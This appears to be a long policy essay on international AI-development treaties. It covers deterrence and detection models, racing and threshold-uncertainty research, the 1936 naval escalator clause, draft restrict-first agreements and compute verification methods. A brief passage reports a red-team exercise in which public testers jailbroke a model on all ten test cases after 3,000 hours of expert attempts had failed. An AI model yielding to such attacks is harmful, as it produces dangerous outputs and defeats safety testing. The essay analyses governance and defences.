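Suppose a state gains *G* by crossing undetected and loses *L* if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability *p*. Cheating pays on average if (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, so compliance pays when

*p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The table shows the detection probability this requires.

| Gain from crossing | Required *p* if the loss is 5 | Required *p* if the loss is 20 |
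|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 33% |
| 20 | 80% | 50% |
| 40 | 89% | 67% |

A state's gain from defecting will probably rise as the trigger approaches, because the state can see more clearly what the next system would do for it. If the loss from being caught stays at 5 while the gain rises from 10 to 40, the probability of detection needed to deter defection rises from 67% to 89%. Verification therefore has to be strongest near the trigger.

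Detection also gets harder near the threshold, because a secret project needs less time to reach it. If inspectors have a 20% chance each month of noticing a secret project, they have about an 89% chance of catching one that takes ten months, about a 67% chance if it takes five months, and only a 20% chance if it takes one month.

The formula holds only if inspectors catch the state in time to stop it. If they catch it afterwards, the state keeps *G* and loses *L*. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 5, it would then cheat even if it were certain to be caught.

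Fear of a rival can also raise *G*. Suppose crossing is worth 10 in itself, but a state believes that its rival is about to cross and that it will lose 30 unless it crosses too. Its gain from crossing is then 40. Inspections that show the rival is complying would bring the gain back to 10, so verification can reassure states as well as deter them.

The model also leaves out the harm that crossing could do to the defector itself. If a state puts the chance of losing control of its new system at 5%, and the resulting harm to itself at 600, the expected harm is 30. This reduces a gain of 40 to 10, and the required detection probability falls from 89% to 67%. A state that puts the chance at 10% wouldn't cross even without monitoring. But deterring a state that puts it at 1% still requires a detection probability of about 87%, so the verification system has to be good enough to deter whichever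 government is least worried about losing control.

### Shifts in power and promises that are hard to keep

War is costly, so both sides should usually prefer a deal that reflects who would win. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that a state that is getting stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, which is a commitment problem. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which shows how large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down even when both sides know all the facts.

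In a simple model, states A and B divide benefits worth 100, and a war would reduce each state's payoff by 10. A has a 70% chance of winning a war today, so it can expect 60 from fighting. If B builds a powerful AI system, A's chance of winning falls to 30%. B could then expect 60 from fighting, so A could get at most 40 from any deal.

B would like to promise A 60 permanently, because that would avoid a war now. But B would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger, so A does better to attack first unless B can hand over enough in advance. In this example, A prefers war only if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 20 points, the amount the two sides together would lose by fighting.

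A conditional treaty could solve the problem by stopping B before the shift. However, B can keep getting stronger until the trigger, and it may later want to break its promise to stop there. A has less to fear if the trigger is set well below the dangerous capability. If A is the leader, it has a similar worry about pausing, because B can't easily prove that it won't use the pause to catch up.

States might respond with sabotage rather than war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to interfere with one another's projects. Barnett and Scher think this scenario stays stable only if states can see rival projects clearly and can damage them. Those conditions may hold while advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but that could change. They rate the risk of war in this scenario as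 high.

### Rushing before an announced limit

Even a state that intends to comply may want to do as much AI development as possible before the restrictions start. In climate policy, the economist Hans-Werner Sinn called a similar problem the green paradox. He argued in 2008 that owners of coal, oil and gas who expect future limits will sell more now, which would lower prices and increase emissions before the limits apply.

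The evidence for the green paradox is mixed. Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf tested the idea in *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?* (2014), using an American programme to reduce acid rain. Congress passed the law in 1990, but the limits on power plants did not begin until 1995. The researchers found strong evidence that coal prices fell between those years, some indication that plants burned more coal, and no evidence that they burned more of the high-sulphur coal that the programme would penalise most. They concluded that market conditions and other regulations had prevented a green paradox.

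In *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (2024), Maya Norman and Wolfram Schlenker found that oil futures fell on days when an American climate bill's odds of passing rose on a prediction market. They estimated that passage would have raised current world oil consumption by 2% to 4%. They inferred this from prices, since the bill never became law and nobody could observe what consumers would have done if it had.

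Prices seem to respond to an expected limit more reliably than quantities do. AI developers may face similar constraints. A company that already uses all its chips can't double its training runs just because a limit is coming, but it could still save time by testing less.

Developers will also have more reason to rush if the treaty lets them keep any model they finish before the trigger, because the last few months then become very valuable. They gain little by finishing early if the restrictions also cover the use of those models. Drafters should also avoid repeating the Montreal parties' decision to base HCFC quotas on future activity.

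### Racing when rivals can see one another

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who cut back on testing to save time. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

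The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose. Armstrong and colleagues derive the probability of disaster for three cases that differ in what teams know. If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the probability is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. The results below come from putting sample values into this formula and the longer ones for the other two cases.

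| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Risk if no capabilities are known | Risk if teams know only their own | Risk if teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about the teams' capabilities can expect cutting safety to improve its chances only modestly. If two teams know that they are nearly level, a small cut can decide the race, so each has a reason to cut more than the other. When everyone's capabilities are known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. A leader that is a full point ahead can be completely safe. Anthropic's current policy similarly promises stronger protections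 if the company has a clear lead.

More information sometimes lowers the risk. In the last row of the table, where enmity is low and capability matters little, the risk is lower when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but not when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

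The model is too simple for its percentages to be forecasts. Teams choose their safety level once, nobody inspects them, and no treaty penalises the reckless. But it raises a problem for verification, because inspections could make states race harder by showing them how close their rivals are. An inspectorate could limit this by reporting only whether each state is below the threshold. Governments might not trust such short reports, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust-building. They also expect that agreements between teams could prevent the race to the bottom that their model predicts.

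### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

The thresholds discussed so far are ones that states want to cross, but a threshold could also mark a danger that they all want to avoid, like a tipping point in the climate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether groups can cooperate to avoid crossing such a threshold. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four conditions.

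Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05. If the group's total fell below a threshold, every member lost €15. The students first announced non-binding pledges and then contributed anonymously. The threshold was 150 chips in some groups, while in others it was set afterwards by a computerised spinning wheel at between 100 and 200.

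With a known threshold of 150, a student who expects the others to give 15 chips each should do the same. Withholding the five expensive chips would save €4.75 but cost €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. With the €0.05 payment, a student gets €0.20 for a chip that costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so all ten students would be better off if everyone gave everything, even though each does better by keeping the €1 chips.

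| What the students did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average group contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (threshold 150, loss €15) | 8 of 10 | 151 chips |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 156 chips |
| The threshold (100 to 200) | 0 of 10 | 77 chips |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 chips |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay ruined it. Four of the groups with an unknown threshold gave enough to have some chance of avoiding the loss, at most 20%, but all four suffered it when the wheel was spun. When the threshold was known, 98% of students gave at least what they had pledged, but when only the threshold was unknown, 82% gave less than they had pledged.

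Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much uncertainty it takes to destroy cooperation. Their theory predicted that cooperation would fail once the range of possible thresholds was wider than 15.8 chips. One more chip is worth €1.55 to the student who buys it, more than it costs, if the range is 10 chips wide, but only €0.80 if the range is 20 chips wide. They reported results for 500 students, again in groups of ten, with ten groups for each version.

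| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation broke down when the range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the theory predicted. The results at 150 and at 100 to 200 match those in the 2012 paper, so they probably come from the same groups rather than a separate replication.

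Experts are far less certain about where AI becomes dangerous than these students were about their threshold. They also don't know how likely each possible threshold is. In experiments of this kind, this makes cooperation even harder, although early signals of willingness to contribute help. Even so, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual harm.

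The experiments are good evidence that the incentives in the theory affect real people, and that a small change in uncertainty can have a large effect. They are much weaker evidence of what governments would do. The students were equal and anonymous, played for a few euros and made one decision that counted. Governments differ in power, deal with each other for decades, answer to companies and voters at home, and can spy on and punish each other.

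The AI problem also has a different structure. The students' contributions added up, so a generous member could make up for one who gave little. Even so, two of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the loss failed because a single member gave much less than promised. If one developer builds a system that nobody can control, the restraint of all the others doesn't cancel the harm, so an AI treaty would always be vulnerable to this kind of failure.

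### A natural danger point and a treaty line

When everyone knows where a catastrophe begins, fear of it can deter parties from breaking an agreement to stay below that point. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces" such an agreement. A limit written into a treaty does not have this effect on its own. If the parties ban training above 10^25 FLOP, training at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP won't cause a catastrophe unless the dangerous capability happens to begin there.

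An exact number in a treaty gives inspectors something definite to check, but it doesn't reproduce the condition in which most of the student groups succeeded. Each state still knows that the real danger may lie far above the line and may be tempted to go a little further, so the parties have to punish violations themselves.

Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion for the climate and point to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. In their 2012 paper, they also suggest technology standards that become more useful as more countries adopt them, as with the rules that reduced oil spills from tankers. A common standard for secure, monitored AI chips might work this way if buyers in member states accepted only chips that met it. Countries that make chips for their own use would have less reason to adopt it.

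### Smaller steps, earlier duties and agreed penalties

Drafters can split one large threshold into several smaller ones. Suppose a state gains 40 by secretly crossing a single threshold and loses 5 if it is caught. Deterring it requires a detection probability of 89%. With four thresholds worth 10 each, a probability of 67% is enough at each. A state that tried to cross all four in secret would have only about a 1% chance of evading every check, if the checks were independent. The lower inspection levels of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty worked on a similar principle.

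More lines also mean more chances to argue over whether one has been crossed, and each line would need its own penalty, whereas Iran faced a single set of UN sanctions.

Another remedy is to start some duties long before the trigger. Barnett and Scher want governments to build what they call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand. They favour an eventual halt but argue that even people who don't should want the ability to stop. In the compliance model, an Off Switch would raise the chance of detection before the gain from cheating becomes large. It would also show which states are serious, because a state that plans to leave near the trigger has reason to resist monitoring that it couldn't quickly remove.

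Proponents of an Off Switch admit that it would be difficult to implement. The parties could begin with reporting and chip registration, then add more intrusive inspections at each step, to avoid putting off states that think the trigger is remote.

Agreeing on penalties beforehand spares the parties an argument during a crisis, but a fixed penalty deters less as the gain from crossing grows. To keep the required detection probability at 67% while the gain rises from 10 to 40, the loss has to rise from 5 to 20. The penalty also has to remain enforceable. If the new AI system makes the defector much stronger, the others may not dare to punish it, which is the commitment problem again. Penalties that take effect before the project is finished, such as cutting off chip supplies, are more credible, as is the forfeit of a deposit the state has already handed over.

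A conditional agreement does not bind a powerful state that never joined. Parties are unlikely to accept strict limits if an outsider can overtake them, so they may want a relaxation condition that releases them from the limits if one does.

### The escalator clause of 1936

Britain, France, the United States and several British dominions signed the Second London Naval Treaty on 25 March 1936. Japan had walked out of the conference, and Italy declined to sign. The treaty included such a release, and signatories later used it.

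The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, barred battleships from carrying guns larger than 14 inches. The limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to a 1922 naval treaty, such as Japan or Italy, failed to accept it by 1 April 1937. This condition was easy to check because everyone would know whether Japan had agreed.

The treaty also limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Under Article 25, parties could exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke them. A party planning to do so had to explain how far it would go and why. The parties would then consult for three months and try to minimise the departures. Each party decided for itself what its national security required, and no independent body determined whether the outsider had broken the limits.

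Britain tried to use these provisions, known as the escalator clause, to pressure Japan. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, the American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, wrote that Britain would ask Japan not to force the others to invoke the clause and so bring down the whole treaty system. Japan declined the 14-inch limit on 27 March 1937, according to Hansard (1937), the British parliamentary record.

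The limit therefore rose to 16 inches. The United States tried once more in June to save the lower limit, asking Britain, France, Italy and Japan whether they would keep to it anyway, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*. In July the United States announced 16-inch guns for its two new battleships. According to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Mounting Big Guns* (1937), officials in Washington thought Japan was refusing all naval limits while Britain and the United States opposed its demand for parity. They did not think the refusal meant Japan wanted guns larger than 16 inches.

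Not every country used the new freedom to fit larger guns. Britain kept 14-inch guns on the five battleships it was building, as The Spectator's *The 16-inch Gun* noted, because changing the design would have delayed ships it needed soon.

The tonnage limit was harder, because it depended on what Japan was building in secret. American newspapers had reported in March 1937 that Japan might build one or two ships of 45,000 tons with 18-inch guns, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *United States* (1937). In February 1938 Japan refused to give Britain, France and the United States information or assurances about its plans. France told the other two that it had been unable to confirm the reports, according to *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*.

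Hull also had doubts. In a telegram to London on 8 March, he wrote that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that an outsider had broken the limits (Hull 1938). He wanted to invoke the clause anyway and have no new upper limit. Britain and the United States gave formal notice a few weeks later. Britain said in its note that because Japan would not deny the reports, it had no alternative but to regard them as substantially correct, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*.

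After three months of talks, Britain, France and the United States agreed on 30 June 1938 to raise the limit to 45,000 tons. The British government had wanted a lower limit, but this was the lowest figure the three could agree on, according to Hansard (1938). Britain said it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European powers would do the same. The gun limit stayed at 16 inches.

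The suspicion turned out to be right. In November 1937, Japan had begun building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, which far exceeded even the new limit. The war that began in September 1939 effectively ended the treaty.

The required consultation did some good, as the United States had initially wanted no limit but ended up accepting one. The parties also managed to act without proof, although their method carried risks. If an AI treaty let parties treat an outsider's refusal to be inspected as evidence of a breach, outsiders would find it harder to hide a dangerous project. But a party that wanted to escape the limits could then rely on rumours, and most governments would refuse to open their military AI projects to inspection under a treaty they hadn't joined.

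A release clause also suits some dangers better than others. A navy facing larger battleships can protect itself by building larger ones. But if the main danger of an AI system is that its developers might lose control of it, building a second one protects nobody. If each such system carries an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, a party that matches an outsider's system raises the total risk from 5% to almost 10%. Drafters could therefore let parties exceed limits meant to preserve a military balance, but keep limits meant to prevent loss of control in force. If an outsider exceeds the second kind of limit, parties could respond with sanctions or restrictions on chip sales.

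## Draft agreements that restrict first, and how compliance could be checked

The naval treaty of 1936 limited battleships from the outset and listed the events that would release its parties. Some AI proposals also start with restrictions and set conditions for lifting them. These proposals are the main alternative to agreements that take effect only after a trigger.

In November 2025, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published a detailed draft of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It wants a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until doing so is safe, which could take decades.

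### A ceiling below existing models

The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only training methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the ceiling to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. People may keep using the 50 to 100 models that had been trained above the ceiling by mid-2025, but nobody may train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

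Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability itself, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Their draft still depends partly on judgements of capability. A technical body can pause an approved training run if the model shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and the draft doesn't define "worrisome".

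An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, oversees this technical body. Both members must agree to any Council decision, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. Either can therefore block a loosening of the ceiling or a tightening, and the power to block a tightening may matter more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the ceiling would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year to keep the permitted capability from rising. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can lower the ceiling immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

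The draft also controls chips. Within 120 days, each party must register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Factories that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

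The most unusual part is a ban on some research. In the website version of the draft, from If Anyone Builds It, *Article VIII* covers better training methods, ways to spread training across many sites, alternatives to machine learning, and advances in making AI chips. The ban is needed because of the same threefold yearly gain in efficiency. After four such years, a developer could match today's 10^24 FLOP model with about 1/81 of the compute, and 16 chips could train it in nine days instead of two years, so without the ban the limit on unregistered chips would soon stop working.

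### Why not wait for a trigger?

Scher and colleagues argue that a pause has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes the related point that once such a model exists, governments have to concentrate on how people run it. Running a model is harder to control than training one because it takes far less computing power. Delay would also let chips spread and give governments time to build secret facilities.

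A limit that takes effect late may also leave less time to respond. *AI breakout time* argues that because existing models help researchers build the next ones, going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous capability will be faster than going from 60% to 80%. A higher threshold would therefore mean a shorter breakout time. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much shorter it would be.

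Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up beneficial AI, cede the American lead, impose costs on industry, and create powers that an authoritarian government could misuse. The speakers on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* count delayed cancer cures among the downsides of an 18-month pause. The downsides of a pause lasting decades would be much greater.

Suppose restrictions cost 10 units a year, while waiting for a trigger adds a 5% chance of missing it and losing 2,000 units, an expected cost of 100. Starting now is better if the dangerous capability is 5 years away, because the restrictions before it appears cost only 50, but waiting is better if it is 20 years away, because they cost 200. States that disagree about timing would therefore still disagree about whether to restrict first, since sceptics would bear the cost of restrictions against a danger they don't expect.

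The other main objection is that such agreements may not be politically feasible. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. A policy advocate quoted by Fortune (2026) said that even among AI company employees who signed a 2026 letter asking for tools to "pace" development, many want the option to slow down rather than an actual pause. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is also pessimistic, but says political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

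The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop four more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and credits American power with most of the restraint by others. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty may still have kept the number lower, but they also think that a single superintelligence built outside the agreement would be comparable to a nuclear war. By that standard, four failures are too many, regardless of whether the treaty or American power prevented more.

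Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, prefer to set thresholds first. If AI research became automated enough to cross one, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest work towards safety or wider use of existing AI. The group is not certain that even this approach would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. But they think their strategy will be impossible without preparation now.

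### Conditions for lifting the limits

A restrict-first agreement doesn't require proof of danger at the start, but someone must eventually decide that it is safe to loosen the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably act as people intend), expert consensus that the methods work, and a globally monitored development project. They leave the details open.

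Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to a compute ceiling and looks for conditions under which they could raise it. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, from arms control to the Montreal Protocol, gave specific criteria for ending the treaty because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly covered how an individual state could leave.

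Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, ranked in the following order. The first is accuracy, which means that the condition captures whether the risk has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper. The second is how much national sovereignty the condition preserves. The third is verifiability, which means that everyone can tell when the parties have met the condition. The fourth is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties. Finke grades the options as follows.

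| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
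| Conditions set later by a new body | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke recommends the last option, combined with a time limit. The restrictions would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. This gives researchers time to learn what safety requires. Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion but doesn't grade this option on it, because its accuracy depends on what the new organisation proposes.

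Finke's agreement is also partly a trigger to negotiate. As with the Moon Agreement, states would sign without knowing the later rules, but restrictions would already be in force, so states eager to build more powerful AI would have a reason to finish the talks. However, the agreement ends unless the parties extend it, so such a state could also reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the ceiling stays unless both Council members agree to raise it, so a state that is behind could keep the leader paused by never agreeing that AI is safe.

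The disagreement over the standard of proof also arises here. If an expert council puts the chance of danger at 30%, a state that wants restrictions whenever the chance exceeds 10% will want to keep the limits, while a state whose threshold is 50% will want to lift them.

Tests for safety can go wrong in the same way as tests for danger. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits by mistake.

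A lack of incidents is also poor evidence that the limits can be lifted. The restrictions may be the only reason the systems are safe, and a state that wanted to prolong the limits could stage an incident.

Finke would let a party withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build, so a longer notice period could keep the parties bound while the outsider caught up. But if a party withdrew to race ahead, the others would have only four months to respond. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

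### What inspectors can observe

Both designs need ways to check compliance. Most available methods detect computing, which is enough to check a compute ceiling but not a capability threshold.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness in 2026 | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Where chips are and who holds them | Wider checks possible in about a year | Computing |
| Data-centre detection | Large sites, from their size and power use | Usable for the largest sites | Computing |
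| Workload checks | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Research experiments | Computing |
| Controls built into chips | The type of work, with the option to stop it | Mostly proposals | Computing |
| Inspectors inside companies | Projects, records and staff communications | No new technology needed, but no agreement allows it | Both |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and banned research | Usable now, but depends on people coming forward | Both |
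| Audits by AI safety institutes | What a model can do | Usable, with the limits described earlier | Capability |

New chips are the easiest to register, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Existing chips are harder to find. *5G CATS* (2026) describes an American indictment over servers worth more than $300 million, which allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. In this and similar cases, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

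In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what purpose could be ready in about a year. Hashim writes in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* that the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location verification for advanced chips.

Size matters a lot for undeclared sites. The next table uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed and their views on how easily governments could find a cluster. The times optimistically assume that larger clusters work as efficiently as small ones.

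| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How easily governments could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easily |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore exceed the draft's ceiling in less than two weeks. Training a model beyond the current frontier takes far more chips and time. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. The low ceiling gives more protection if inspectors can enforce it, but a ceiling near the frontier is much easier to enforce.

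Workload checks are for known sites, where a developer might hide training among permitted uses. Training on many chips at once repeats the same steps, so the chips' electricity use follows a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can pick up this pattern, and that a test based on it catches most hidden runs within a day. Runs using the best concealment method still escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but they needed 93% more compute for the same result. A run that would normally take 100 days would take 193, giving inspectors more time to find it by other means.

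These results are promising but early, because *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is based on measurements from a single Nvidia H200, while a large data centre has many thousands of chips and an owner who may interfere with the sensors. Inspectors could also rerun samples of the declared work to see if the results match. Or they could require slow connections between chips, which make large training runs impractical but still allow people to use existing models.

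Controls inside the chips could eventually replace some inspections. Scher and colleagues expect versions that can resist a capable government to take another two to five years to develop. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) says that enforcement mechanisms are still largely policy proposals rather than designs that engineers could build. *The Closing Window* suggests that if states don't trust the monitoring, they could demand to see everything the chips are doing or, as a last resort, switch them off and let rivals confirm it. Shutting them down would be convincing, but it would also end the economic benefits of running existing models.

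None of these hardware checks can distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one trained with the same compute. They also miss capability gained through inference, which Ansari describes as the main way frontier systems now become more capable. On a power meter, such work would look the same as ordinary use of a model.

Inspectors inside companies could see more. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors get broad access to AI companies' buildings and read-only access to their messages and work records. They could learn what a model can do, what the company plans to train next, and whether its researchers are working on banned methods. Inspections need no new technology. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, which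 makes interviews practical. But inspectors can only check companies they know about. Whistleblowers can reveal the same things at other sites, though one in a secret military project takes a much greater risk than one in a Californian company.

### Chips that run models but cannot practically train them

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which would rely on hardware for much of its enforcement. Factories would stop making chips suitable for training frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These would run existing models efficiently but restrict operations that training requires. As the old chips wore out or were retired, states would lose the ability to resume the race quickly.

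Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, argue in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that such a pause could last a decade or more. Their argument relies on bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. They assume that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify the other's compliance.

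Some suitable chips already exist. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) mentions the HC1, a chip from the start-up Taalas with one language model built into the silicon. Manufacturers have had little reason to make such chips because new models soon replace old ones, but a pause would remove that problem. More flexible chips are less secure: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that developers could probably adapt some current inference chips for training without much effort, and estimates that making them reliably unsuitable for training would take one to four years.

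The old chips would need monitoring until then, so the proposal still depends on a good register and on workload checks. In the English version of their article, published by Mint, the researchers acknowledge that the pause might fail without a complete enough count of existing chips. They also warn that today's leading developers could become privileged monopolists.

Better algorithms are probably the greater threat to a ten-year pause. If efficiency kept improving threefold each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years and two after ten. Progress would probably slow because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but it would have to slow a lot for the pause to last ten years. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) rejects the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint, citing better algorithms,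 gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market. A hardwired pause seems likely to delay the race by years, but delaying it a full decade may also require limits on research.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

Inspections that show whether a state is complying can also expose secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this problem often prevents agreements. A state will sign only if it can verify that its rival is complying, but the rival will refuse if the inspections would expose secrets that weaken its security. An agreement is possible only if some level of transparency allows verification without creating that danger.

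A register of AI data centres could also serve as a list of targets. Iran cited a similar worry as its reason for keeping inspectors away from its bombed nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues, however, count it as an advantage that governments could more easily disable chips in declared facilities. Inspectors inside a laboratory could also learn the methods that keep a company ahead. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a lead that could shrink quickly if Chinese inspectors read American companies' messages.

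Suppose an agreement is worth 10 units to a state, and it can choose among three levels of monitoring:

| Monitoring | Chance of detecting a violation | Cost of exposed secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters | 40% | 1 |
| Power meters and reruns of declared work | 70% | 4 |
| The same, plus inspectors inside companies | 90% | 15 |

If deterring violations requires a 67% chance of detection, the second level of monitoring is enough, and the state has a net gain of 6 units. When the gain from cheating grows near a trigger, the required chance may rise to 89%. Only the third level achieves that, but it would leave the state worse off than with no agreement. A state might therefore accept monitoring in the early years and reject it near the trigger, when it is most needed.

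Better technology can provide the same level of assurance while revealing less. For example, a power meter doesn't need to show a model's weights. Scher and colleagues would also use more automated checks at sensitive sites, give foreign inspectors less access there, and forbid inspectors to take data away. Whole-company inspections offer strong assurance immediately but expose almost everything.

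A pause may also become harder to verify over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries whose computing power keeps growing while they pause. As it grows, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving less time to respond. In one example, the countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months. Verified, matched safety research by both countries extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months.

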